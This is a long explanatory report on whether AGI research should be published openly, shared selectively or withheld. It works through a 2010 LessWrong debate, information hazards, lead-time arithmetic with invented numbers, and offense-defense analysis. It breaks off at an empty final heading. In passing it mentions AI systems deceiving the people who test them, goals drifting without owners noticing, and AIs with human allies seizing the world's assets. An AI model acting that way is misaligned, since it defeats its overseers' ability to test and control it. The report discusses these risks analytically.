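# Publishing AGI Research Openly or Sharing It Selectively

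## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers inside and outside those companies think such a system could do enormous damage if its builders don't know how to make it safe. For anyone who thinks so, deciding whether to publish is harder than in most of science. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that would bring AGI a year closer. She can post it online, where everyone interested will read it, including careless people. She can also send it only to a few colleagues whose judgement she trusts, or keep it within her own group.

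Open publication means making a result available to anyone, promptly and without conditions. Selective dissemination means sharing it only with chosen recipients, so that it reaches responsible researchers sooner than irresponsible ones. Withholding means keeping it within the group that found it. In practice these categories overlap. A manuscript sent to two hundred trusted people is close to public, and a result is still partly withheld if the published paper omits a setting the method needs to work.

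### An exchange from 2010

LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI, hosted an early and unusually explicit argument over this choice. The argument took place in the comments on Daniel Burfoot's *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, posted in 2010, no later than 20 May. Burfoot argued that AI had fallen short of its promises because its practitioners had the wrong idea of scientific method, and that the field should become an empirical science of learning to predict. He promised to give the details over the following weeks.

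Some commenters complained that Burfoot had not yet said what the proposal was, and others argued with him about computer science, mathematics and induction. One asked instead whether he had thought about friendliness, the site's term at the time for an AI having goals compatible with human welfare. This commenter passed on Anna Salamon's analogy that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the safety of advanced AI, had to discover differential equations before anyone else discovered algebra. Algebra stands for knowing how to build a system clever enough to be dangerous, and differential equations for the much harder task of knowing how to build one that predictably follows its makers' rules. If Burfoot's ideas were right, he was about to teach the public how to build a dangerous system.

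Another reader called the task absurd, since nobody gets to differential equations without learning algebra on the way. That is a fair objection to the analogy as first told. In the corrected version, the institute had to reach differential equations before anyone *unconcerned with friendliness* discovered algebra. This version is about who knows what, and when, and it allows the careful group to learn algebra as long as it doesn't teach it to others.

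One commenter thought it sensible for Burfoot to keep quiet, and put the general question in a form that is still useful. Should a responsible AGI researcher publish results for any other AGI researcher to see, or control their spread so that they reach responsible researchers at the best achievable rate relative to irresponsible ones? A "result" here meant an idea that took a long time to identify, even if it might not work. The commenter favoured control, and advised researchers to join a group with a responsible approach to AGI.

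Maximizing the relative rate, as the formula requires, can lead to a bad plan. Suppose a field has a hundred responsible researchers and a hundred irresponsible ones. Telling only five responsible researchers gives a ratio that no other plan can beat. Telling eighty, with a leak to four irresponsible ones, gives a ratio of only 20 to 1, but it does far more good if the result is useful and the leak does little harm. Let *b* be the average benefit when a responsible researcher learns the result and *h* the average harm when an irresponsible one does. Telling five has a net benefit of 5*b* and telling eighty has a net benefit of 80*b* − 4*h*, so telling eighty is better whenever *h* is less than 18.75 times *b*.

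For a method of testing whether a model deceives its operators, *h* may be close to zero. For a recipe that lets one careless team build something catastrophic, *h* is huge, and the harms can't simply be added up because the first careless team may be enough to cause the catastrophe. The choice therefore depends on the size of the benefit and the harm as well as on who learns of the work first.

Commenters in the same thread objected to the case for control on different grounds. One objection was that understanding how intelligence works is necessary for building any AGI, including a safe one, so suppressing the research holds back safe and unsafe AGI alike. Another was that the worry was overblown. Much of it rested on the idea of a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that people have no time to correct mistakes, and the sceptic recalled that the economist Robin Hanson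 had put the chance of this below 1%. (A different commenter reported that Hanson himself doubted ever having given that figure.) One reply was that even a 0.1% chance was too high to want public discussion of how to build an AI. The commenter who had framed the question added that if an unsafe AI could do great damage without a hard takeoff, researchers should control the spread of results in that case too. This second reply seems better, because the case for control depends on the possible harm being large, and a hard takeoff is only one way such harm could happen.

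The most persistent objection was that controlled dissemination resembles "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. A group that hides its research must hope both that it is on the right track and that nobody else stumbles on the same thing. The defender replied that this criticism applies where a tested, peer-reviewed alternative exists, and none existed for AGI. The defender's closest precedent was the decades after the Second World War in which the great military powers restricted technical knowledge. This reply answers half of the objection, because it explains why a group might have no proven method to adopt. But such a group has even more reason to want outsiders to check its work.

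Burfoot complained that he looked like a crackpot to people who thought he was wrong and a danger to humanity to people who thought he might be right. He expected to need a decade to convince mainstream scientists, and pointed out that he was offering a good question and no answer. Deciding whether to publish is awkward because a researcher usually has to do it before knowing whether the idea works, and showing it to other people is one of the main ways to find out. Nobody in the thread, for or against, could tell whether Burfoot's would work. Learning to predict from large amounts of data did later become the basis of large language models, though this is no evidence that the post had any part in it.

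### Results, hazards and responsible people

The 2010 definition of a result covers only ideas, but laboratories can now share more than ideas. This report defines an AGI result as any finding that brings AGI closer or shows how to make it safe, including an idea, an algorithm, a training method, code, a trained model or a measurement. The definition includes safety findings because the people who make them face the same choice about sharing them, and because it isn't clear in advance which purpose a finding will serve.

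The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that arises from spreading true information. A harmful rumour can be corrected, but a working method for building something dangerous contains no error to correct. A failed idea about AGI may waste a lot of people's time, but it is not an information hazard in this sense, so Burfoot's proposal put nobody at risk if it was wrong.

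A responsible researcher is one who would delay or stop rather than build a system not known to be safe, and who would not share results with people who would build it. The second condition is needed because someone who would never train a dangerous model might still describe the method at a conference.

People disagree about who meets this definition because "not known to be safe" leaves open whose standard of knowledge applies. In the 2010 thread, Hanson pointed to the interim report of a panel convened by AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, whose members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" and of a large-scale loss of control. Researchers who accept the panel's view can publish with a clear conscience, but those who reject it will see publishing as reckless. When the defender of control suggested checking whether sceptics had learned the relevant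 skills, another participant objected that the defender had already excluded AGI researchers for having a stake in the answer and was now excluding people who hadn't read enough about AGI, which would leave hardly anyone except amateurs who agreed.

Any list of trusted recipients has the same problem. Whoever draws it up is likely to judge friends and like-minded colleagues responsible, and will almost certainly include themselves. The definition also concerns what people *would* do under pressure, perhaps years later, with a rival close behind and a great deal of money at stake, and no one can observe that directly. The concept can still be useful, since banks routinely lend on guesses about future conduct. But a policy of selective dissemination depends on how accurate the guesses are, and it has to allow for some of them being wrong.

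### What can be open

"Openness" covers several practices. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), uses the word by default to mean releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He also discusses openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and warns that these don't all have the same strategic implications. Trained models should be added to this list as a separate category.

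Ideas, code, data and trained models differ in how much work they leave the recipient. Implementing a scientific idea takes time and skill, so, as Bostrom notes, its originator may keep an effective monopoly for a while even after telling everyone. Code and data each remove some of that work, and a trained model removes most of it. An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run, so the recipient gets the finished capability without paying for the training. A developer can release such a model while withholding the data and training code, so outsiders can use the model but not reproduce it.

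Safety techniques are methods for making a system behave as intended or for noticing when it doesn't. Knowledge of capabilities is knowledge of what a system can do, and it can be shared without revealing how the system does it. For example, a laboratory that announces it has automated a difficult task tells every competitor that the task is possible, but doesn't give them the method. An organisation's goals are what it intends to build, how it means to use it and what would make it stop. Outsiders who know these goals can hold the organisation to them, but the knowledge doesn't help them build a rival system.

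Each of these is a matter of degree. Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions" and points out that even the most open laboratories of his day could have gone further, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices or hiring out staff to help other groups with similar problems. No laboratory was likely to install the webcams and microphones, so almost none could be called "fully open." Disclosing research is also separate from permitting its use. A company can patent an algorithm and publish it, so that anyone may read it but the company decides who may use it.

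When Bostrom wrote, the leading developers ranked fairly high on most of these scales. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the source code, and all four had released software platforms for machine learning. The newly founded OpenAI had openness in its name. People changing jobs also carried ideas between firms. Companies closer to commercial applications were already more secretive. As of late 2026, frontier developers keep much of what goes into their strongest models unpublished and have not released some of the models they have built. Papers and open-weight models are still being published, so the field has spread out along the scale more than it has moved to one end.

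Bostrom also distinguishes between a general rule that pushes every developer to share and one laboratory's decision to share, and this distinction affects how to interpret any evidence about openness. The rule might reduce investment in research, because firms would earn less from their own ideas. A single laboratory's decision mostly doesn't change other firms' incentives, which makes it more plausible that it speeds up progress, although Bostrom cites an economic model in which even unilateral sharing slows growth by crowding out private research. A researcher deciding whether to share a result is making a unilateral decision. The effect of everyone doing the same is a separate question, though also worth asking.

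### Three ways it can go wrong

The most familiar danger is deliberate misuse, in which somebody uses a capability to hurt people. Bostrom's examples include cyber attacks, new tools for terrorists and the targeting of political dissidents. Deciding whether to publish is easy when a result has one obvious harmful application. For example, Bostrom had heard nobody call for releasing the code of autonomous weapons. Basic research is harder to deal with because it is general. A better learning algorithm is exciting because it works on many problems, so its discoverer can't publish it for use in medicine alone.

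Even a well-meaning team can build carelessly, training a system it doesn't understand well enough to control, perhaps because it believes the danger is small. Salamon's analogy describes this harm. Checking recipients for malice doesn't prevent it, and a sincere, brilliant, overconfident researcher may be the worst person to tell.

A small group may also end up with too much power, because it alone has the strongest systems and knows how to make them. In the 2010 thread, one participant objected that the Singularity Institute and its community had no right to appoint themselves stewards of humanity. The reply was that the institute planned for its AGI to be guided by an extrapolation of every living person's wishes, weighted equally. The intent is admirable, but the plan is a weak safeguard because people outside the group would have to trust it to keep to the plan, and the more secret its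 work, the less they could check.

A policy that reduces one of these harms can easily increase another. Releasing a powerful model's weights makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise the technology, but also makes the model available to any criminal with adequate hardware. Sharing a method among ten careful laboratories keeps it from careless ones for a time, but gives the ten an advantage over everyone else. Withholding a discovery about what current systems can do may keep the idea from attackers, but also from people who would have prepared a defence.

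Treating the dimensions of openness separately partly eases this problem. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, while openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. He favours partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. A laboratory could do that without publishing its training methods. Outside supervision would partly address concentrated power, but it would not by itself give the supervisors a share of it.

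How to resolve the remaining conflicts depends partly on whose welfare counts. Bostrom distinguishes the interests of people alive now from a sum of well-being in which future generations count equally, and observes that the long-run case for openness may differ between the two. If faster progress would cure diseases, delay harms people who are ill today. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live over the next million years will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the chance of losing that future. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a result, including who would misuse it and how soon, and still disagree about whether to publish it.

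## Estimating who gains from a published result

The commenter who framed the choice in the discussion of *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry* wanted results to reach responsible researchers faster than irresponsible ones. Counting months instead of people turns this into a simple calculation. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. Suppose the fastest responsible group would finish building AGI in 36 months and the fastest irresponsible group in 48. The responsible side then has a lead of 12 months, which it can spend testing and repairing its system before anyone less careful has one. If a new result saves the responsible groups *R* months and the irresponsible groups *I* months, then

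change in the responsible groups' lead = *R* − *I*

These numbers, like the others in the example below, are made up to show how the decision works.

### A worked example

Suppose open publication would save the responsible groups 2 months and the irresponsible groups 6. The responsible groups might gain less because they already had most of the idea, or because they would spend some of the saved time on checks. The responsible groups would then finish in 34 months instead of 36, and the irresponsible groups in 42 instead of 48. Both would finish sooner, but the responsible groups would be worse off because their lead would fall from 12 months to 8, a change of 2 − 6 = −4.

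The discoverer could instead send the result only to responsible groups. This saves those groups 1.5 months, slightly less than open publication would, because some people who would have improved the idea never see it. If somebody leaks the result, which happens with probability *q*, the irresponsible groups still save their 6 months. The expected change in the lead is 1.5 − 6*q*, which is zero when *q* is 25%, so selective sharing is better than telling no one only if the probability of a leak is below 25%.

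Selective sharing beats open publication over a much wider range, because 1.5 − 6*q* is greater than −4 for any leak probability below about 92%. If the chance of a leak is 50%, selective sharing loses 1.5 months of lead in expectation, withholding loses none, and open publication loses 4. So if a selectively shared result would probably leak, that is a decent reason to withhold it but a poor reason to publish it openly.

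This assumes that the irresponsible groups wouldn't have found the result themselves. If they would have found it within 3 months anyway, publication saves them at most 3 months. Open publication then shortens the lead by only 1 month, and the break-even leak probability for selective sharing rises to 50%. If they were only 1 month away, open publication would increase the lead.

| Time in which irresponsible groups would find the result themselves | Change in lead from open publication | Expected change from selective sharing | Selective sharing beats withholding if *q* is below | Selective sharing beats open publication if *q* is below |
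|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or more | −4 months | 1.5 − 6*q* | 25% | 92% |
| 3 months | −1 month | 1.5 − 3*q* | 50% | 83% |
| 1 month | +1 month | 1.5 − *q* | any value | 50% |

The same limit applies to the responsible groups, who can't save 2 months on a result they would have found themselves in a week. The timing of a leak matters too. If the irresponsible groups would find the result in month 3 and somebody leaks it in month 2, the leak saves them only a month, and the lead still grows by half a month. A result only has to stay secret until other people would have found it themselves. To use the calculation on a real result, a researcher would need evidence about how long rediscovery takes and how the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients.

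### What the lead leaves out

In the example, open publication moves the irresponsible groups' finishing date from month 48 to month 42. Safety researchers then have 6 fewer months to solve the safety problem before those groups finish, although the lead shrinks by only 4. If a result saved both sides 6 months, the lead wouldn't change, but safety researchers would still lose 6 months.

Half a year matters more when less time is left before AGI, and nobody knows how much is left. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 as the year by which respondents put the chance at 50%, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when asked about automating every occupation,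 respondents gave 2098, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap. Six months is less than 3% of the 18 years between the survey and 2042, but it is a quarter of the time left if AGI is two years away.

Some months are also more useful for safety work than others. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes in one of his models that safety work goes fastest just after an AGI-capable system exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a while before deployment. The lead is therefore especially important, because responsible groups can use it at the end, when they have the finished system to study. But it only helps if the leading group stops to test. A responsible group would do so by definition, but a company with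 impatient investors might not.

Averaging the outcomes with and without a leak can also mislead. Suppose the necessary tests take 5 months, the responsible groups have a 6-month lead, and the chance of a leak is 10%. Selective sharing would lengthen the lead by 0.9 months on average. But the groups already have enough time for the tests, so a longer lead does them little good, while a leak would cut it to 1.5 months. They should probably keep the result to themselves despite the average gain.

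Real laboratories are often hard to classify as responsible or irresponsible. A laboratory might fully intend to wait until its system is safe, but abandon that plan if a rival were within three months of catching up. Whether it behaves responsibly depends on how close its rivals are, which publication can change. A laboratory that tests everything carefully and then publishes all its methods is just as hard to classify.

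Access to a result can also change how much risk a group is willing to take, which subtracting one number of months from another can't measure. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a team might refuse to launch a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone but be willing to launch at 20%. A technique that halves the danger would then raise the risk from that team from zero to 20%.

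The discoverer may also misjudge who is responsible. Suppose she sends the result to a single group and is sure it won't leak. If the group is responsible, the lead grows by 1.5 months. If it isn't, an irresponsible group saves 6 months and the responsible ones save nothing. With probability *p* that she is right, the expected change in the lead is 1.5*p* − 6(1 − *p*) months, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%, a high standard for a guess about future conduct. Her mistake might also mean that the responsible groups never had the lead, because the group she counted as their front-runner was irresponsible.

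### Who could use a public result

The 6 months in the example also depend on the irresponsible groups having the skill to use what they read. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give a reason to doubt that the malicious ones have this skill. Plenty of knowledge about very dangerous technologies is already public, and there are many terrorist groups, yet these groups make "scant use" of it. Goertzel and Pitt think the explanation is mostly sociological, in that people who join terrorist groups tend not to have learned to turn published research into working systems.

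Suppose a malicious group gets only a tenth of the benefit that a skilled team would get. It then saves 0.6 months instead of 6, and open publication increases the responsible groups' lead over it by 1.4 months. In this example, open publication helps the responsible groups as long as the malicious group gets less than a third of the benefit that a skilled team would get.

Goertzel and Pitt were developing an open-source AGI project, OpenCog, and they describe their preference for openness as intuitive. They admit they can't estimate the size of the effect, and that people don't understand well how safe they are now, given what is already on the internet and in textbooks. The observation still seems worth weighing against the most alarming stories about publication, in which the first terrorist to download a paper builds the machine it describes. It doesn't reduce the worry about careless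 groups, because an overconfident laboratory with excellent engineers can use a published method.

It is also unclear how long the observation will hold. Goertzel and Pitt were writing in 2012, before anyone had an AI assistant that could write and debug software on request. If malicious groups have failed mainly for lack of skill, a capable assistant could supply some of it. It couldn't supply money or a large stock of computer chips, and its developer may have trained it to refuse such requests. Still, AGI results seem easier to misuse this way than most dangerous knowledge, because using them mostly involves programming and running experiments on computers. An assistant can do much more of that than of the physical work of making a weapon.

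If assistants let the malicious group extract half of the benefit instead of a tenth, that group would save 3 months, and open publication would shorten the lead by 1 month instead of lengthening it by 1.4. The historical record that Goertzel and Pitt relied on can't show whether this has happened, since the groups in it had no such help. But a researcher can't take a paper back once people have copied it, so she has to consider who will be able to use her result in five years, when the assistants are better, as well as who can use it today.

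### What a month of delay is worth

Protecting the lead may delay AGI and its benefits. The participant in the 2010 thread who found even a 0.1% chance of a hard takeoff too high linked to Bostrom's 2003 argument that avoiding existential catastrophe matters more than avoiding delay. If civilisation could one day spread through a large part of the universe, every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible good lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would forfeit the whole future.

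Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about 10 million years, or one per cent of that time. The same arithmetic sets an extreme standard for publishing. A month is about one twelve-billionth of a billion years, so a researcher who accepts the argument shouldn't publish a result that brings AGI forward by a month if doing so adds more than a one-in-twelve-billion chance of catastrophe.

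This argument favours safety over speed, but it doesn't always favour secrecy. If withholding a result makes a catastrophe more likely, perhaps because a careless group pulls ahead unnoticed, the argument favours publishing. The researcher still has to work out which choice is safer, which she can't do by calculating how much is at stake.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that every year counts equally. Suppose instead she values each year 3% less than the one before, the medium discount rate in Bostrom's 2026 paper. A billion constant years are then worth only about 33 years at today's value, and a percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about four months.

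The most direct reply to the argument is that delay harms people now alive. Bostrom himself considers their interests in the 2026 paper, which deliberately sets aside future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they could expect to live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

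The 97% figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. More importantly, the simple model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could push work towards less scrupulous developers.

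In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing. That reading is a little unfair, because Bostrom's paper often recommends a pause before deployment. But Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote, also worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Living people have an interest both in AGI arriving soon and in surviving its arrival.

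In the invented example, publishing one result openly saves the responsible groups 2 months and sharing it selectively saves them 1.5, so selective sharing delays them by half a month. Suppose, generously to open publication, that AGI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. The delay would then mean about 2.5 million more deaths, or roughly 0.03% of the world's population. If open publication raises the chance of human extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points compared with selective sharing, it will cause more deaths than it prevents in expectation, even if future generations count for nothing. So a person can accept Bostrom's 97% and still favour selective sharing, because the choice is between two dates half a month apart.

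### How large the risk is

People who think the risk from AGI is tiny will find even 0.03 points hard to believe. Robin Hanson, whose disputed estimate of a hard takeoff came up in the 2010 thread, explained his view more fully in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). He describes "foom" as a scenario in which a small team finds a big improvement to its AI, uses the improved system to find more, and within hours to months has something more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He thought this was much less likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the idea's best-known advocate, did, and argued that a low estimate makes work on AI risk much less valuable now.

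Hanson returned to the subject in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), where he expected mostly gradual change, with many competing AIs and companies that have good reasons to test them. This time he estimated the probability of the foom scenario, putting it at "much less than one percent" in an extract that readers discussed on LessWrong under the same title. He argues that foom requires a sudden large advance, a technology that improves almost everything, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long, all of which are rare. He says it also requires the AI to become an agent whose goals change radically without its owners noticing. One reader objected that an AI's goals needn't change, since they could be wrong from the start, and that people were already building agents.

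If Hanson is right that secrets rarely last, withholding results won't achieve much, but laboratories that become good at withholding them would weaken one of his reasons for dismissing foom. His estimate also covers only foom. In the Quillette essay, he accepts that a coalition of AIs and human allies could seize most of the world's assets and leave most people dead, though he thinks law and the fear of retaliation make such grabs rare.

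*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes existential risk from AI as mainly an ideological distraction, arguing that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment by 2025. That record is weak evidence about systems that didn't exist yet. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

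Surveys don't resolve the disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Portfolio reports that the median had risen to 10% by December 2024. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited to that later survey replied, and its authors think it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because they found their sample through published papers and those companies have been publishing less. Secrecy about research has therefore made it harder to learn what the people closest to it believe.

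A researcher deciding whether to publish a result needs to estimate how much that publication would change the risk. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that publishing openly rather than sharing selectively would raise the existing risk by one hundredth of its current level. If she starts from the survey's 10%, open publication adds 0.1 percentage points, more than enough to outweigh the half month that living people would gain. If she starts from 1%, it adds only 0.01 points, and open publication is better for living people. Someone who gives full weight to future generations would choose selective sharing in both cases.

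## Judging whether a result helps safety or capability more

How much a published result changes the risk from AGI depends partly on whether it does more to make AI systems safe or to make them powerful. Many results do some of both, which makes it much harder to decide what to share.

### Speeding up protective work

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called the general idea differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be completely effective, but they might still affect how quickly technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come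 as late as possible.

Withholding a result can be worthwhile even if somebody will discover it eventually, because the timing of a discovery affects how much good or harm it does. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Differential technological development*, discusses a version of the premise that discovery is inevitable, in which people will obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless research more or less stops. But a vaccine does far more good a year before an outbreak than a year after it, even if both were inevitable. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) proposes managing the timing of AI and synthetic biology in this way, on the model of low-emission technologies and climate change.

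The principle favours publishing results that speed up safety work more than capability work, and holding back the rest. In an invented example, AGI is 48 months away and a method for making it safe is 60 months away, so AGI would arrive 12 months too early. A result that saves safety researchers 5 months and capability researchers 2 would cut that gap to 9 months.

A result that shortens both safety and capability work by 10% helps safety only slightly. AGI would take 43.2 months instead of 48, and safety would take 54 instead of 60, so the shortfall would drop from 12 months to 10.8. Such a result can never change which comes first, because it shortens both times in the same proportion. It can also do harm if some of the preparation can't go any faster. A government that needs 45 months to set up an inspectorate would have been ready 3 months before AGI, but would now be ready 1.8 months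 after it.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom argues that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so add to their own advantage. Publishing such a result would give that advantage away, much as publishing AGI research can shorten a responsible group's lead.

In the same passage, Bostrom also recommends getting superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology, and because people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later. By 2017 he was more cautious, and considered the effect of faster AI uncertain for anyone who weighs all generations equally. People who accept the principle can therefore still disagree about whether AI is the dangerous technology or the protective one.

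### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more detailed test, which is whether publishing a result would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent the misuse. The test leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so a result could fail it and still be worth publishing.

As in the lead calculation, an attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have discovered the method himself or got it from other attackers anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the possibility that another research group would soon publish the same thing, because they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because they are sure another will, they can all end up releasing something that none of them wanted public. This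 is a good reason for a common rule, but a researcher acting alone still has to consider whether withholding her result would achieve anything.

The attacker must also be able to use the paper. That depends on whether he reads and understands it, whether he has what else he needs, such as staff, computers or money, and whether defensive knowledge transfers to attack, as when somebody uses a detector's design to evade it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The zone is different for each part of a release. A deep idea mostly helps strong teams that had just missed it, while code and trained models mostly help weaker or poorer teams.

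Defenders, too, benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. Enough people must also start working on a defence, a good defence must be possible, and it must reach everyone who needs it at an acceptable cost. There may be no good defence if the weakness is part of how the system works, if nobody can detect the attack, or if the attack is too powerful to resist.

The table applies these factors to a flaw in a widely used program and to a training method that makes models more capable.

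| Factor | Flaw that a patch can fix | Training method that makes models more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments might, but most criminals wouldn't |
| Can attackers use it? | Often at once, if somebody supplies the attack code | Only with skill and computing power, unless somebody releases a trained model |
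| Would defenders get it anyway? | Not always, since a program may have many hidden flaws | Large technology companies might |
| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, and they know exactly what to fix | Perhaps, but the method doesn't tell them which misuse to expect |
| Is there a good defence? | Yes, often within weeks | It depends on the misuse, and some misuses have none |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Usually, through automatic updates | Slowly, if people and institutions have to change their habits |

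Most of the rows support telling everyone about the software flaw, at least once the vendor has had time to write a patch, but most support caution with the training method.

AI researchers borrowed many of their early arguments about disclosure from software security. When OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field, and some of its critics also used arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update can change.

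Automatic detection solves only part of the problem. The team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring ordinary calls. Some knowledge helps defenders even less. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

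They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They reason from examples and don't count cases, so their conclusion is a reason to examine a result carefully but doesn't settle whether publishing any particular paper would make misuse worse.

### When the attacker is a careless developer

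A laboratory that accidentally loses control of its AGI is not an attacker in the usual sense, because it intends no harm. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could cover such cases if "attacker" meant anyone who uses a technology negligently or puts other goals ahead of avoiding its risks.

The factors on the attacking side still apply to careless laboratories, but they are often more worrying there. A careless laboratory can probably use what it reads, unlike the terrorist groups that Goertzel and Pitt describe. It is also more likely than those groups to discover the method on its own, which reduces the harm from publishing. Publication would make the most difference to careless laboratories that are slightly behind the best ones.

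Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that sharing results with everyone disproportionately helps incautious groups. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI were very careful, the other 10% might be the most likely to scale up and deploy a powerful model. The argument depends on whether the careless groups can compete, since one that can't afford chips gains little from a paper on training enormous models.

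The factors on the defending side change more. A careless developer doesn't want an accident, so a clear warning might persuade it to stop, whereas the same warning might give a terrorist ideas. The fix is also made to the technology itself, so a discoverer can sometimes delay publication until she has fixed the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a text generator that produces offensive material. Delaying its release is like giving a software vendor time to write a patch, but nobody knows how long it would take to make an AGI safe.

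Even after somebody finds a fix, every developer has to adopt it. Some might refuse if it makes their systems slower or less capable, and one refusal might be enough for a catastrophe. Problems are also harder to detect if a system can deceive the people testing it. And if a system could overpower humanity, there might be no effective defence once an accident had begun. The possibility of accidents therefore strengthens the case for publishing warnings and fixes, but does little to support publishing a powerful training method.

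### How open safety work already is

A laboratory with a general policy of openness will release both safety and capability results. Bostrom argued in 2017 that more openness across AI research might speed up capability work more than safety work, because safety work was likely to be fairly open anyway and so had less to gain. He also thought safety work might be harder to divide among many scattered researchers. But he suggested that outsiders might be less biased about safety than a developer's own staff, and more willing to work on it as a public good.

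Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits his claim fairly well. Wasil and colleagues report that the company said in 2023 that it rarely published its capability work, but it publishes a good deal about safety. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released the code of an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues released the code of agents that search for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one's supervision. If a laboratory like this began to publish everything, most of the new material would be about capability.

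However, a company that has made safety part of its public identity may not be typical. Some safety research is also secret. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

Bostrom's argument also gives too little weight to how safety researchers use capability results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested safety methods on several developers' open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Researchers outside the large laboratories depend on such models even more, because they can't experiment freely on private ones. Releasing a capable model can therefore help safety work even when every safety paper is already public. How much it helps depends on how well lessons from open-weight models apply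 to the strongest systems.

### Results that serve both ends

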